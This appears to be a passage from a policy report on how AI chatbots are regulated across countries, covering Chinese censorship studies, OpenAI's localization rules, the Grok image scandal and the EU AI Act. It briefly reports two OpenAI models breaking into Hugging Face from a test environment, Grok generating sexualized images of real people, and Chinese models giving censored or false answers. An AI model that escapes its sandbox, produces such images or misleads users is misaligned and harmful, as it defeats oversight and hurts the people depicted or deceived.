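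Most of these models are now old. Liu and colleagues tested ten models in a study published in September 2026, changing only one feature of a request at a time. For example, they kept a political request the same but set it in China, in a foreign country or in an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution can't easily explain this pattern, which matches earlier research on what Chinese censors delete from social media. The difference in refusals between requests about China and those about other places appeared in open-weight models too.

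Results depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for its GPT-5. But the overall rate doesn't show which topics DeepSeek avoided, and these included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

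*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tried to separate censorship from sensible caution about propaganda. It compared how willing 19 models were to help with benign claims and with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. For ten models, willingness dropped by less than 10 percentage points on the critical claims. Claude Opus 5, an American model, was more willing to help with the critical claims (83%) than with the benign ones (70%). The paper attributed part of the low scores of two Chinese developers to political censorship.

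### What the studies can't separate

Suppose a Chinese model doesn't answer a question about a protest. Censors may have removed reports of the protest from the internet before the developer collected its data. The developer may have removed them itself, or trained the model to refuse. Or a filter in the service may have blocked a correct answer. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these causes, and Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference.

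There is some suggestive evidence about timing. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, was based on a version from before the measures took effect. But this is only one model, and it may have differed from the others in many ways.

Liu and colleagues also can't tell whether a restriction is in the model's weights or in the service. But they found that models could distinguish criticism from attempts to organize people even when the models refused both, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for those refusals.

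Researchers could put the same questions to a developer's own chatbot and to a downloaded copy of the same model. Any refusals that disappear in the copy must come from the developer's service. It is harder to separate the effects of deliberate training from those of gaps in the training data, because outsiders rarely see the data or how the model was trained.

### The government's reasons and the objections

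In a published question-and-answer text, Chinese officials gave false information, misuse of personal data, data security and discrimination as reasons for the measures. They said they wanted to protect national security and the public interest while helping the technology develop. Gong (2023), in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, an article in a state newspaper, also mentioned the danger of fraud.

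Most of these aims, and most of the 31 risks, would be uncontroversial elsewhere. Objections based on free expression mainly concern the political ones. The rule against harming the country's image restricts true statements as well as false ones, since a true statement can harm that image. The rule can even lead chatbots to give false answers, as the answer about Liu Xiaobo suggests, although the same measures tell providers to make their answers more accurate.

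Companies also have reason to refuse more than the law requires, because the authorities can suspend a service that allows too much. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some criticism that could hardly help anyone organize a protest. The standard's 5% limit on wrong refusals discourages this, but only for subjects that the testers consider acceptable. It is also difficult for the public to find out what is missing, because only the person who asked sees a refusal, whereas people can notice and count deleted posts.

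### What a separate version costs

The most visible drawback is duplicated work. The standard calls for new test questions every month and new keywords every week, and each important update to the model requires another internal assessment. A company that makes six important updates a year would have to repeat the Chinese assessment six times, on top of its tests for other markets. Apple's customers in China have also waited two years for a reduced set of features.

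Unlike a car adapted to drive on the left in Britain, a chatbot adapted to one country's rules can also mislead people about facts. If two students ask who Liu Xiaobo was, the one in Singapore may learn about the Nobel laureate, while the one in Shanghai may get a refusal or a made-up answer. They might not know that their answers differed, and the 2023 measures don't require the chatbot to mention that the law has limited its reply. OpenAI's policy on local versions, covered in the next section, sets limits on such differences.

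The restrictions can also spread to countries that don't require them. Suppose a Brazilian company builds a history tutor on an open-weight Chinese model. Its pupils may get refusals or distorted answers about China. In effect, the Chinese developer has applied its strictest rule everywhere, perhaps because one model was cheaper than two. The Brazilian company can retrain the model, and Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most weren't the hardest to get around. But the company first has to notice the problem, which is unlikely if it tests the tutor only on Brazilian history.

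*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* says Chinese speakers living abroad could be harmed in this way. They have left the area where the censorship applies but may still use tools that reproduce it.

An American developer that avoids Chinese models and has no Chinese version or Chinese users could still absorb some of China's restrictions through its training data. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that examined how Chinese state media enter CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use to train language models. According to Liu and colleagues, such material can make a model's answers more favorable to the institutions and leaders the material promotes. Fortune notes that the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

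## Country settings chosen by developers: OpenAI's localization policy and Grok's image limits

Some governments have asked OpenAI for AI systems adapted to their countries, and in February 2026 the company published limits on how far these local versions may differ. xAI did not restrict the image tools of its chatbot Grok until January 2026, after users had made thousands of sexualized pictures of real people and two governments had blocked the chatbot.

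### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version to use the country's language and accents, follow its laws and reflect its culture. In ChatGPT, localization may change the tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must disclose this in each response, along with the type of information removed and the reason. It must also identify anything OpenAI has added.

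In the announcement, OpenAI named one project, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI was also exploring pilots with other countries, which it didn't name.

A school curriculum is fairly easy to localize, because it mostly determines which subjects students learn and in what order. History is harder because governments can disagree about it. Estonia regards its absorption into the Soviet Union in 1940 as an occupation, while Russia's government has described it as lawful. An Estonian course can spend a week on 1940 where a Portuguese course spends five minutes, but OpenAI's policy calls for ChatGPT to give students in both countries the same facts if they ask whether Estonia joined willingly.

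### The rules behind the policy

The policy relies on the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with the highest first:

| Level | Who sets it | Relevance to local versions |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | Nobody can override these rules in a conversation |
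| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | Rules can vary by product or by the user's age |
| Developer | Companies that build on OpenAI's models | They can give the model a point of view |
| User | The user, or defaults in the Spec | Includes the default of giving an objective account |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec | Includes the default of not avoiding controversial topics |

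OpenAI can create a country setting by adding a system message to each conversation. Users may not know the message exists, so they depend on OpenAI to tell them about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment never to use such messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

The Spec also contains two groups of "red-line principles". The first applies to every use of OpenAI's models. It rules out helping with severe harms such as genocide, persecution, mass surveillance and child abuse, and forbids large-scale manipulation and exclusion. The second, which includes the promises about transparency and the limits on localization, covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other companies that use its models and organizations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the second group, but doesn't require them to.

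This leaves a large gap, because the rule about tone and substance doesn't bind a ministry that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model is supposed to comply. A ministry could likewise ask for favorable answers about its pension reform, unless this amounted to manipulation or broke OpenAI's usage policies. According to the Spec, users can always turn to OpenAI's own products for a transparent version, but this doesn't help people in countries where ChatGPT is unavailable.

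Even the Estonian pilot may fall into this gap. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions, and the Spec only encourages administrators of such subscriptions to follow the second group of principles.

OpenAI revises the Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI announced a reorganized edition on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with an earlier one and found the red-line principles unchanged. He also found more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" in the explanation of what root rules are for, which he considered a bad change. That phrase doesn't specify which country's laws apply to a chatbot used in many countries, and the answer may depend on where the user is.

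### When the law requires an omission

According to the Spec, localization should never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February announcement states the rule without this exception, although its promise to disclose legally required omissions implies one.

Under the exception, OpenAI treats a government's request differently from a law. The policy requires the company to refuse if a minister asks it to play down a famine, but if parliament forbids chatbots to give the death toll, OpenAI may comply as long as ChatGPT tells users what kind of information is missing. The omission still changes the balance of facts, but the notice lets users know to look elsewhere.

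Disclosure is probably the best a company can do if it wants to obey a censorship law and still treat its users honestly. But a determined government can turn its request into a law. The red lines against persecution, manipulation and exclusion should still hold, since they have no stated exception for legal compliance, but the Spec doesn't define how much a government can remove before the result counts as manipulation.

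A government could also ban the notice, since telling people that the death toll is missing draws attention to it. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or leave the country, and its policy doesn't specify which it would choose.

The Spec's rule on sensitive subjects, "No topic is off limits", has a different weakness. Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and mentions that China censors discussion of them. One rejected answer describes the square as a site of parades and national celebrations. Nothing in it is false, but it avoids what the user obviously wanted to know.

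Because the rule is only a guideline, localization may override it even when no law requires this. Other parts of the Spec would probably still forbid the evasive answer. One bans steering users by refusing to engage with controversial topics, and another, a user-level rule, bans withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

### Three test requests

The Spec illustrates the difference between tone and substance with a user's question about jirgas, the councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value them and also mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer suggests that modern courts should replace jirgas. An answer can therefore be respectful in tone and still report the criticism. The distinction is harder to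 apply to three other requests.

Britain governs the Falkland Islands and Argentina claims them. An answer in Spanish can call them the Islas Malvinas, because that is their usual name in Spanish. But under OpenAI's localization policy, ChatGPT shouldn't tell people in Buenos Aires that the islands are Argentine and people in London that they are British. It would be harder to judge two answers that contained the same facts but gave most of the space to different sides. This should also break the policy, even if every sentence were true, because the balance would differ.

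Some laws prescribe the answer to a question. India, for example, makes it an offense to publish a map of the country that doesn't match the official one, which includes all of Kashmir. Google Maps has shown users in India a solid border around Kashmir and users elsewhere a dotted one. Under the legal exception, ChatGPT could also show users in India the solid border, but it would have to add that Indian law had determined it.

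When a country bans a book, the law's effect on a chatbot depends on what the user asks for. A law against selling a novel may not stop a chatbot from summarizing its plot or explaining the ban. If the law also forbids reproducing the text, ChatGPT can leave out the passages, say that it has done so and still discuss the book. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss the novel at all, but this would remove more than the law requires. A local version may use a more respectful tone toward the religion whose followers the novel offended, as long as it still describes what the novel contains.

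**Denial of the Armenian genocide.** Cyprus made it a crime in 2015 to deny the Armenian genocide, while Turkish prosecutors have charged writers, including the novelist Orhan Pamuk, over their remarks about the killings. A question about what happened should get the same answer in both countries. Under the Spec, the model should give most weight to the positions with the best evidence, so it shouldn't treat the dispute as evenly balanced. It can report that genocide scholars widely call the killings a genocide and that the Turkish government rejects the term. If Turkish law required OpenAI to remove the scholars' view, ChatGPT would have to disclose the omission.

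A request for an essay denying the genocide is different, because the user wants an argument. The Spec generally allows arguments from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Its example is an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the approved answer still mentions the millions of deaths his regime caused. OpenAI could refuse to write the denial essay only in countries where denial is a crime, or everywhere. Refusing everywhere would be a strictest-rule policy, and it would also mean refusing a teacher in a country where denial is legal who wanted an example for students to refute.

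In all three cases, the policy works best for factual questions. It is less clear about selection and emphasis, and about requests for a one-sided answer.

### Measuring whether answers differ

People outside OpenAI would need to run experiments to find out whether it keeps its promise. A model's answers can vary by language even without a country setting, as Pan and Xu found when they asked models political questions in Chinese and English.

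A test of localization has to separate language from location. For the Falklands, researchers could ask the same question in four ways:

| | User in Argentina | User in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in Spanish | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Asked in English | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If the facts in the answers differ between groups 1 and 3, which share a location, the language of the question is the likely cause. If they differ between groups 1 and 2, the cause is probably a country setting or another product feature that depends on location, such as local search results. Researchers would have to turn web search off and use new accounts without stored memories. They could then score each answer against a list of key facts, such as who governs the islands and who claims them.

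The test needs many repetitions because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If a fact appears in a share *p* of answers and each group contains *n* answers, the margin of error for the difference between two groups (at 95% confidence) is about

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 90%, the margin is about 8 percentage points with 100 answers per group and 2.6 points with 1,000. A small study could therefore detect a setting that removes a fact completely, but could easily miss one that makes the fact appear slightly less often.

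OpenAI released its own test suite in March 2026 (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The suite is meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that newer models follow the Spec better than older ones, but this kind of test is a poor way to find small differences between countries.

### The Grok images

Grok is built into X, Elon Musk's social media platform. In late 2025, X users discovered they could post a photo of a real person and have Grok alter it. Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would put the person in revealing clothes. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found Grok produced as many as 6,700 sexualized images per hour during one 24-hour period in late December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images showing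 child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

Governments and the company then responded within about a week:

| Date in January 2026 | Step | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Grok tells users that only paying subscribers can use its image features | No country limit reported |
| Before 14 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | Their own territory |
| 14 | California announces an investigation | California |
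| 14 | X stops Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | All users |
| 14 | X geoblocks the generation of images of real people in such clothing | Countries where this is illegal |
| 15 | The Philippines bans Grok | Its own territory |

NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) describes the subscriber limit and quotes Musk calling efforts to stop such images an "excuse for censorship". Charging for the feature meant fewer people could use it and probably made abusers easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still make the images. AFP's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026) reported that the Philippine ban came a day after X announced its stronger limits. Britain and France also said they would keep up the pressure.

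### Which limits were worldwide

News reports differed on where Grok's image-editing limit applied. The Associated Press's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI* said it applied only where such images are illegal, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* said it applied worldwide.

X's statement, which DW quoted, supports the second reading. Its sentence about editing applies the limit to all users, including paid subscribers, and mentions no country. The next sentence restricts image generation only in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". "All users" could conceivably mean only that subscribers had lost their exemption, but X would then have had no reason to mention jurisdictions for generation but not for editing.

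A limit that applies in every country may still not cover every version of Grok. The sentence about editing refers only to the Grok account on X, while the geoblock also covers "Grok in X". Vergnolle notes that xAI offers Grok in three variants.

Editing was a better candidate for a worldwide rule because the person in the photo may live in a different country from the user. For example, a user in a country without a relevant law could upload a picture of a woman in Manchester and post the altered version on X, where her colleagues can see it. Geoblocking based on the user's location would not protect her. Country-specific rules work better for cars, because a car driving on the left in Britain doesn't endanger people in France.

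The same reasoning applies to images that Grok generates from a written description, since those also show real people and can cross borders. X may have considered them less dangerous because a description usually produces a convincing likeness only of someone famous, whereas photo editing works on anyone. It may also have wanted to keep as much of the feature as the law allowed. But a politician or an actor in a country that bans such images still has no protection from users elsewhere.

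A geoblock also requires the company to decide where the images are illegal. Laws differ on whether a bikini counts as sexual, whether the person has to be identifiable and whether making the image is an offense if nobody shares it. Users can often get around the block with software that disguises their location. The worldwide limit avoids both problems, but it stops people from editing their own holiday photos and shops from changing the swimsuit on a consenting model.

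X went from a subscriber limit to a worldwide one in five days, which suggests that outside pressure caused the change. The timing doesn't show which government had the most influence, because Indonesia and Malaysia acted first but California announced its investigation on the same day as X's new limits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the flood of images "shocking", according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

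### What happened afterwards

The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by early December 2026. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

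She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave built-in chatbots out of their reports. Requiring an assessment could affect the product more than a geoblock does, because a platform has to look for risks before users complain. But the requirement only works if the Commission enforces it, and almost a year after the images appeared, the Commission had not yet done so in this case.

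The Commission has already fined X 120 million euros over its blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court, and the US Justice Department has applied to support the challenge. That dispute doesn't decide whether Grok's images broke the law, but it suggests that the US government would also object to a penalty over them.

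A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people, part of the AI Act, took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators haven't vigorously enforced the existing ones. However, a specific ban is easier to apply than a general duty to manage risk.

### Publishing limits before a scandal

OpenAI's red lines would have ruled out some of these images in advance, because they prohibit using its models to create child sexual abuse material in any country. They don't specifically mention sexualized images of adults, so a company with similar published principles could still have to decide after a scandal whether a picture of an adult in a bikini is acceptable.

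The effect of published rules also depends on the people and systems that carry them out. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behavior and can't cover every situation. According to Vergnolle, internal xAI documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. A detailed policy would have had little effect without enough people to test the image tools.

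Even so, publishing the limits first lets a government negotiating a local version of ChatGPT see what OpenAI has said it won't change, and lets outsiders test the product against a written promise. This is easier with specific rules than with a general description of good character. Mowshowitz draws this contrast between the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue.

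However, OpenAI wrote its promise by itself and can change it without anyone else's agreement. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation can together block an amendment to it, but users in Estonia have no comparable way to stop OpenAI from widening its exception for legal compliance.

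## The EU AI Act: when one market's rules spread and when they do not

The EU's AI Act, unlike OpenAI's promises about local versions, binds every company that wants European customers. If a company follows the Act everywhere, users in Brazil or Canada get a product shaped by a law their governments had no vote on. This is one form of the Brussels effect, and whether it happens depends largely on which part of the product a rule affects.

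### Rules about behavior and rules about process

The Act's behavioral rules are mainly bans and disclosure duties. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. One of the nine, the ban on creating facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, concerns how something is built rather than how it behaves.

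高 in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) describes the Act's disclosure duties. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output. Organizations that use AI must label deepfakes, and a shop whose cameras read customers' emotions must put up a sign. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million.

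The process rules cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, need risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document their models and have a copyright policy. If a model is advanced enough to pose "systemic" risks, its developer must also assess and reduce those risks.

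The Act covers companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it also covers companies outside the EU when someone uses their system's output inside it. For example, the Act applies to a Canadian firm whose software ranks job applicants for an employer in Munich, even if the firm runs the software only in Canada. EU vehicle rules, by contrast, apply to a car only if it enters the EU.

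### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the AI Act's timetable. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance harder than expected.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Disclosure duties; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
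| December 2, 2026 | The ninth ban; machine-readable marks for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

By December 2026, the bans and disclosure duties all apply, but the main rules for high-risk systems do not. A company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before those rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption would suit a headlamp better than software its maker retrains every few months, and it gives companies a reason to launch early. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and argues that the amendment only gave the EU more time.

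The ninth ban covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the ban by marketing a system for this purpose, or by failing to take reasonable and adequate steps to prevent such images when they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system.

The ban would not have covered many of the Grok pictures. It excludes realistic images of partly undressed adults that don't reveal intimate parts, such as a picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini. X's own limit on editing photos is stricter on this point.

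### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. She identified five conditions under which one market's rules spread to others:

| Condition | Meaning | Does the AI Act meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the market would cost companies too much | Usually, with about 450 million people in the EU |
| Regulatory capacity | The authorities can write and enforce good rules | Partly; by March 2026 only eight of 27 member states had reported setting up their contact points for enforcement |
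| Strict standards | The rules demand more than those elsewhere | Often, but California and New York are stricter on companion chatbots |
| Inelastic targets | The people or activities regulated can't easily move elsewhere | Mostly, because European consumers stay in Europe |
| Non-divisibility | One version for all markets is cheaper than several | It varies from rule to rule |

The first four conditions explain why a company would follow a strict rule in Europe, but only the fifth gives it a reason to follow that rule in Brazil too.

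Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish this *de facto* effect, in which companies apply EU rules elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Governments may copy the EU because they think its law is good, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because trade terms encourage them to. A *de facto* effect can also lead to a *de jure* one, as in Vogel's account of car emissions.

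### Where a developer can split a model

Suppose a company has already built a version that complies with EU law. Let *D* be the cost of building and maintaining a second, unrestricted version, and *L* the profit it would lose by using the EU version everywhere. It does better with a single version when

*D* > *L*

If training a second model would cost a company $100 million, and selling the EU version everywhere would lose it $30 million in profit outside the EU, it should sell the EU version everywhere. An on-screen notice is different, because software that shows it only to users in the EU might cost just $50,000. The company should drop the notice elsewhere if keeping it would lose more than that in business. If users hardly mind the notice, keeping it everywhere is still cheaper. A rule can therefore spread even when the product is easy to split, as long as following the rule everywhere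 costs the company very little.

The calculation differs for a model's training, its filters and its user interface.

The initial training is the most expensive part of building a model to duplicate. If a copyright rule keeps certain books out of the training data, the developer can't restore them for American users with a setting that changes by location. The Act's preamble also says developers should follow the copyright policy wherever they train the model. Later training, such as teaching a model to refuse certain requests, costs much less to repeat, so a developer can more easily make a regional variant at that stage.

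An output filter can check where a user is and block an image only there, as X did with its geoblock. The ninth ban lets companies choose among several safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The same rule could therefore change a model for everyone or only for users in Europe, depending on how the company complies.

A notice that the user is talking to an AI is easy to switch on or off by country. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that companies might keep the notice everywhere anyway, because removing it could look dishonest.

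Machine-readable marks are a special case because images cross borders. A picture made in Brazil may end up in a German advertisement, so a company has a reason to mark all its output. OpenAI marks images with signed records of a file's origin (C2PA) and a hidden watermark (SynthID), and has extended both methods to audio. But the EU duty can't fully explain the spread of these marks, because OpenAI began adding C2PA records to images in 2024, well before the duty applied, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

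### Signing or refusing the code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. No Chinese developer has signed it.

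xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its choice fits the cost argument, because a company can't easily confine a copyright rule to Europe. Meta refused the whole code, which it considered too restrictive, as TechInformed reported.

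The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in other ways. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A signature is much weaker than a type approval because it doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies.

Some of the code's commitments are hard to limit to one region. Commitment 8 requires companies to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Companies must also give these people enough money, staff and computing power. A company that releases one model worldwide would gain little from setting up this structure for Europe alone.

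The code may have changed companies' practices less than its list of signatories suggests. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. But OpenAI had published its own safety framework in 2023, before the Act became law. The code's drafters may have drawn on existing industry practice as much as they changed it.

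Enforcement could provide clearer evidence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. In one of these incidents, in July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. If the Commission's questions lead a company to retrain its model, users outside Europe will probably get the changed model too.

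Three civil society groups pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties for the most advanced AI models rest on companies' own declarations. For these models, the EU therefore relies on something closer to American self-certification than to its own type approval for cars. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it.

### Features and models withheld from Europeans

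Siri AI, the best-known feature missing from the EU, is a poor example of the AI Act's influence. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* announced that the assistant would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that year's software. Apple blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. It said EU regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely.

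Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on its Macs and its headset. The AI Act applies equally to assistants on Macs and iPhones, so it can't explain why Apple treated the devices differently. The DMA can, because the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under it but not the Mac's.

Apple's explanation isn't neutral evidence of how burdensome the law is. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman saw the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. In October, Gurman thought Europeans would have to wait at least another five months.

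Meta, by contrast, has kept launching products in Europe despite refusing the code. In December 2026, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced that its personal AI agent was "Now in the EU", which suggests that other markets had it first. A late launch alone is weak evidence of the AI Act's effect, because it could also be due to legal work, translation or ordinary business planning.

Developers of open-weight models can't switch off a feature in one region, but they can forbid its use there in their license. Meta's license for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. Meta had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute with European regulators at the time was about training on personal data.

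The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licenses of several of its Hunyuan models. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't be the only reason.

The AI Act may still discourage open releases. It exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risks (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September 2026, Meta wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights of its new model, Muse Spark 1.3. If it keeps them private, people outside Europe won't get them either, but Meta might make that decision for commercial reasons.

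### Laws in other countries

Governments have borrowed parts of the EU's approach, but there is no general move toward copying the Act.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is fairly close to the EU's. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, requires companies to tell users about AI and label its output, and makes some foreign companies appoint a local representative. But it has no list of banned practices, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that is closer to the EU model because it bans some uses and sets stricter rules for high-risk ones. The bill then went to the lower house.

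Japan chose a different approach in 2025, with a law that promotes AI and relies on guidance and cooperation instead of fines. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and Faveri and colleagues thought it unlikely to return in the same form. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires reasonable care to avoid discrimination by AI, and by 2025 a task force was working on changes to it.

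Similar laws don't prove that one government copied another, because legislators often respond to the same problems. South Korea's local representative requirement and risk categories probably draw partly on the EU's, but California and New York wrote their laws on AI companions after harm to their own residents.

### Washington's objections

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. EU officials had said that each company could decide for itself, and Meta's refusal to sign supports that claim. But the same article reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so companies face some pressure to sign.

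The US government also opposes international regulation because it fears it would hold back innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied in October 2026 that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). She said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking a global agreement. The EU also supports a Finnish-Norwegian plan for a global organization that would keep watch on the safety of AI, which another 20 governments have signed. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, EU leaders hoped an agreement had become more likely.

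Virkkunen's reply doesn't address a different objection, that EU rules can affect Americans who have no vote in the EU. The EU could answer that it regulates only its own market and that companies decide what to sell in Ohio. This is legally true, but a company isn't entirely free to choose when a second model would cost $100 million.

### The 2022 forecast and the evidence so far

Siegmann and Anderljung published their predictions two years before the EU adopted the Act.

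| Forecast in 2022 | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large American companies would apply EU rules to some high-risk systems elsewhere | Too early to test |
| Models used in many products might carry EU rules abroad | The final Act added rules for such models, and most large American developers signed the code |
| There was a modest chance that AI labels would spread | Labels have spread, but other governments also require them |
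| Some governments would copy parts of the Act | South Korea partly did; Japan and the US federal government did not |
| China was more likely than the US to copy the EU | China's 2023 chatbot rules took effect a year before the Act did |
| The EU's laws on digital platforms might affect AI products in Europe more than the AI Act | Apple withheld Siri AI because of the DMA |

The last forecast looks especially accurate. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected most of the platform laws' effects to stay in Europe, because companies could cheaply treat Europe separately, and Apple did so. Their assumption that the EU had a high capacity to regulate looks weaker now that it has had to postpone the high-risk rules.

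The process rules for general-purpose models are the most likely to have spread in practice, since companies assess and document a model once for all markets. We can't tell how much of this work they would have done without the EU. Europeans did get different products in the cases of Siri AI and the licenses, but laws other than the AI Act explain Siri AI and probably much of the licensing. There is little sign so far that the AI Act's own bans and disclosure duties have led companies to make EU-only versions.

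Researchers could test whether the EU's disclosure duties spread by recording what the same chatbot tells users in Germany and Brazil over time. If a notice appeared in both countries in August 2026 and Brazil had no such rule, the EU's rule would be the likely cause. The high-risk rules will be a harder test from December 2027, when a company that sells recruitment software in both countries will have to decide whether to give Brazilian applicants the same protections as German ones.

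## Accepting another country's AI tests: existing steps and proposals

A company that sells recruitment software in both Germany and Brazil may have to show in each country that it treats applicants fairly. If Germany accepted tests done in Brazil, the company could avoid repeating much of the work. Governments already accept each other's tests for products such as radios and medicines, but no two are publicly known to have formally agreed to do so for AI.

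### Accepting results or accepting rules

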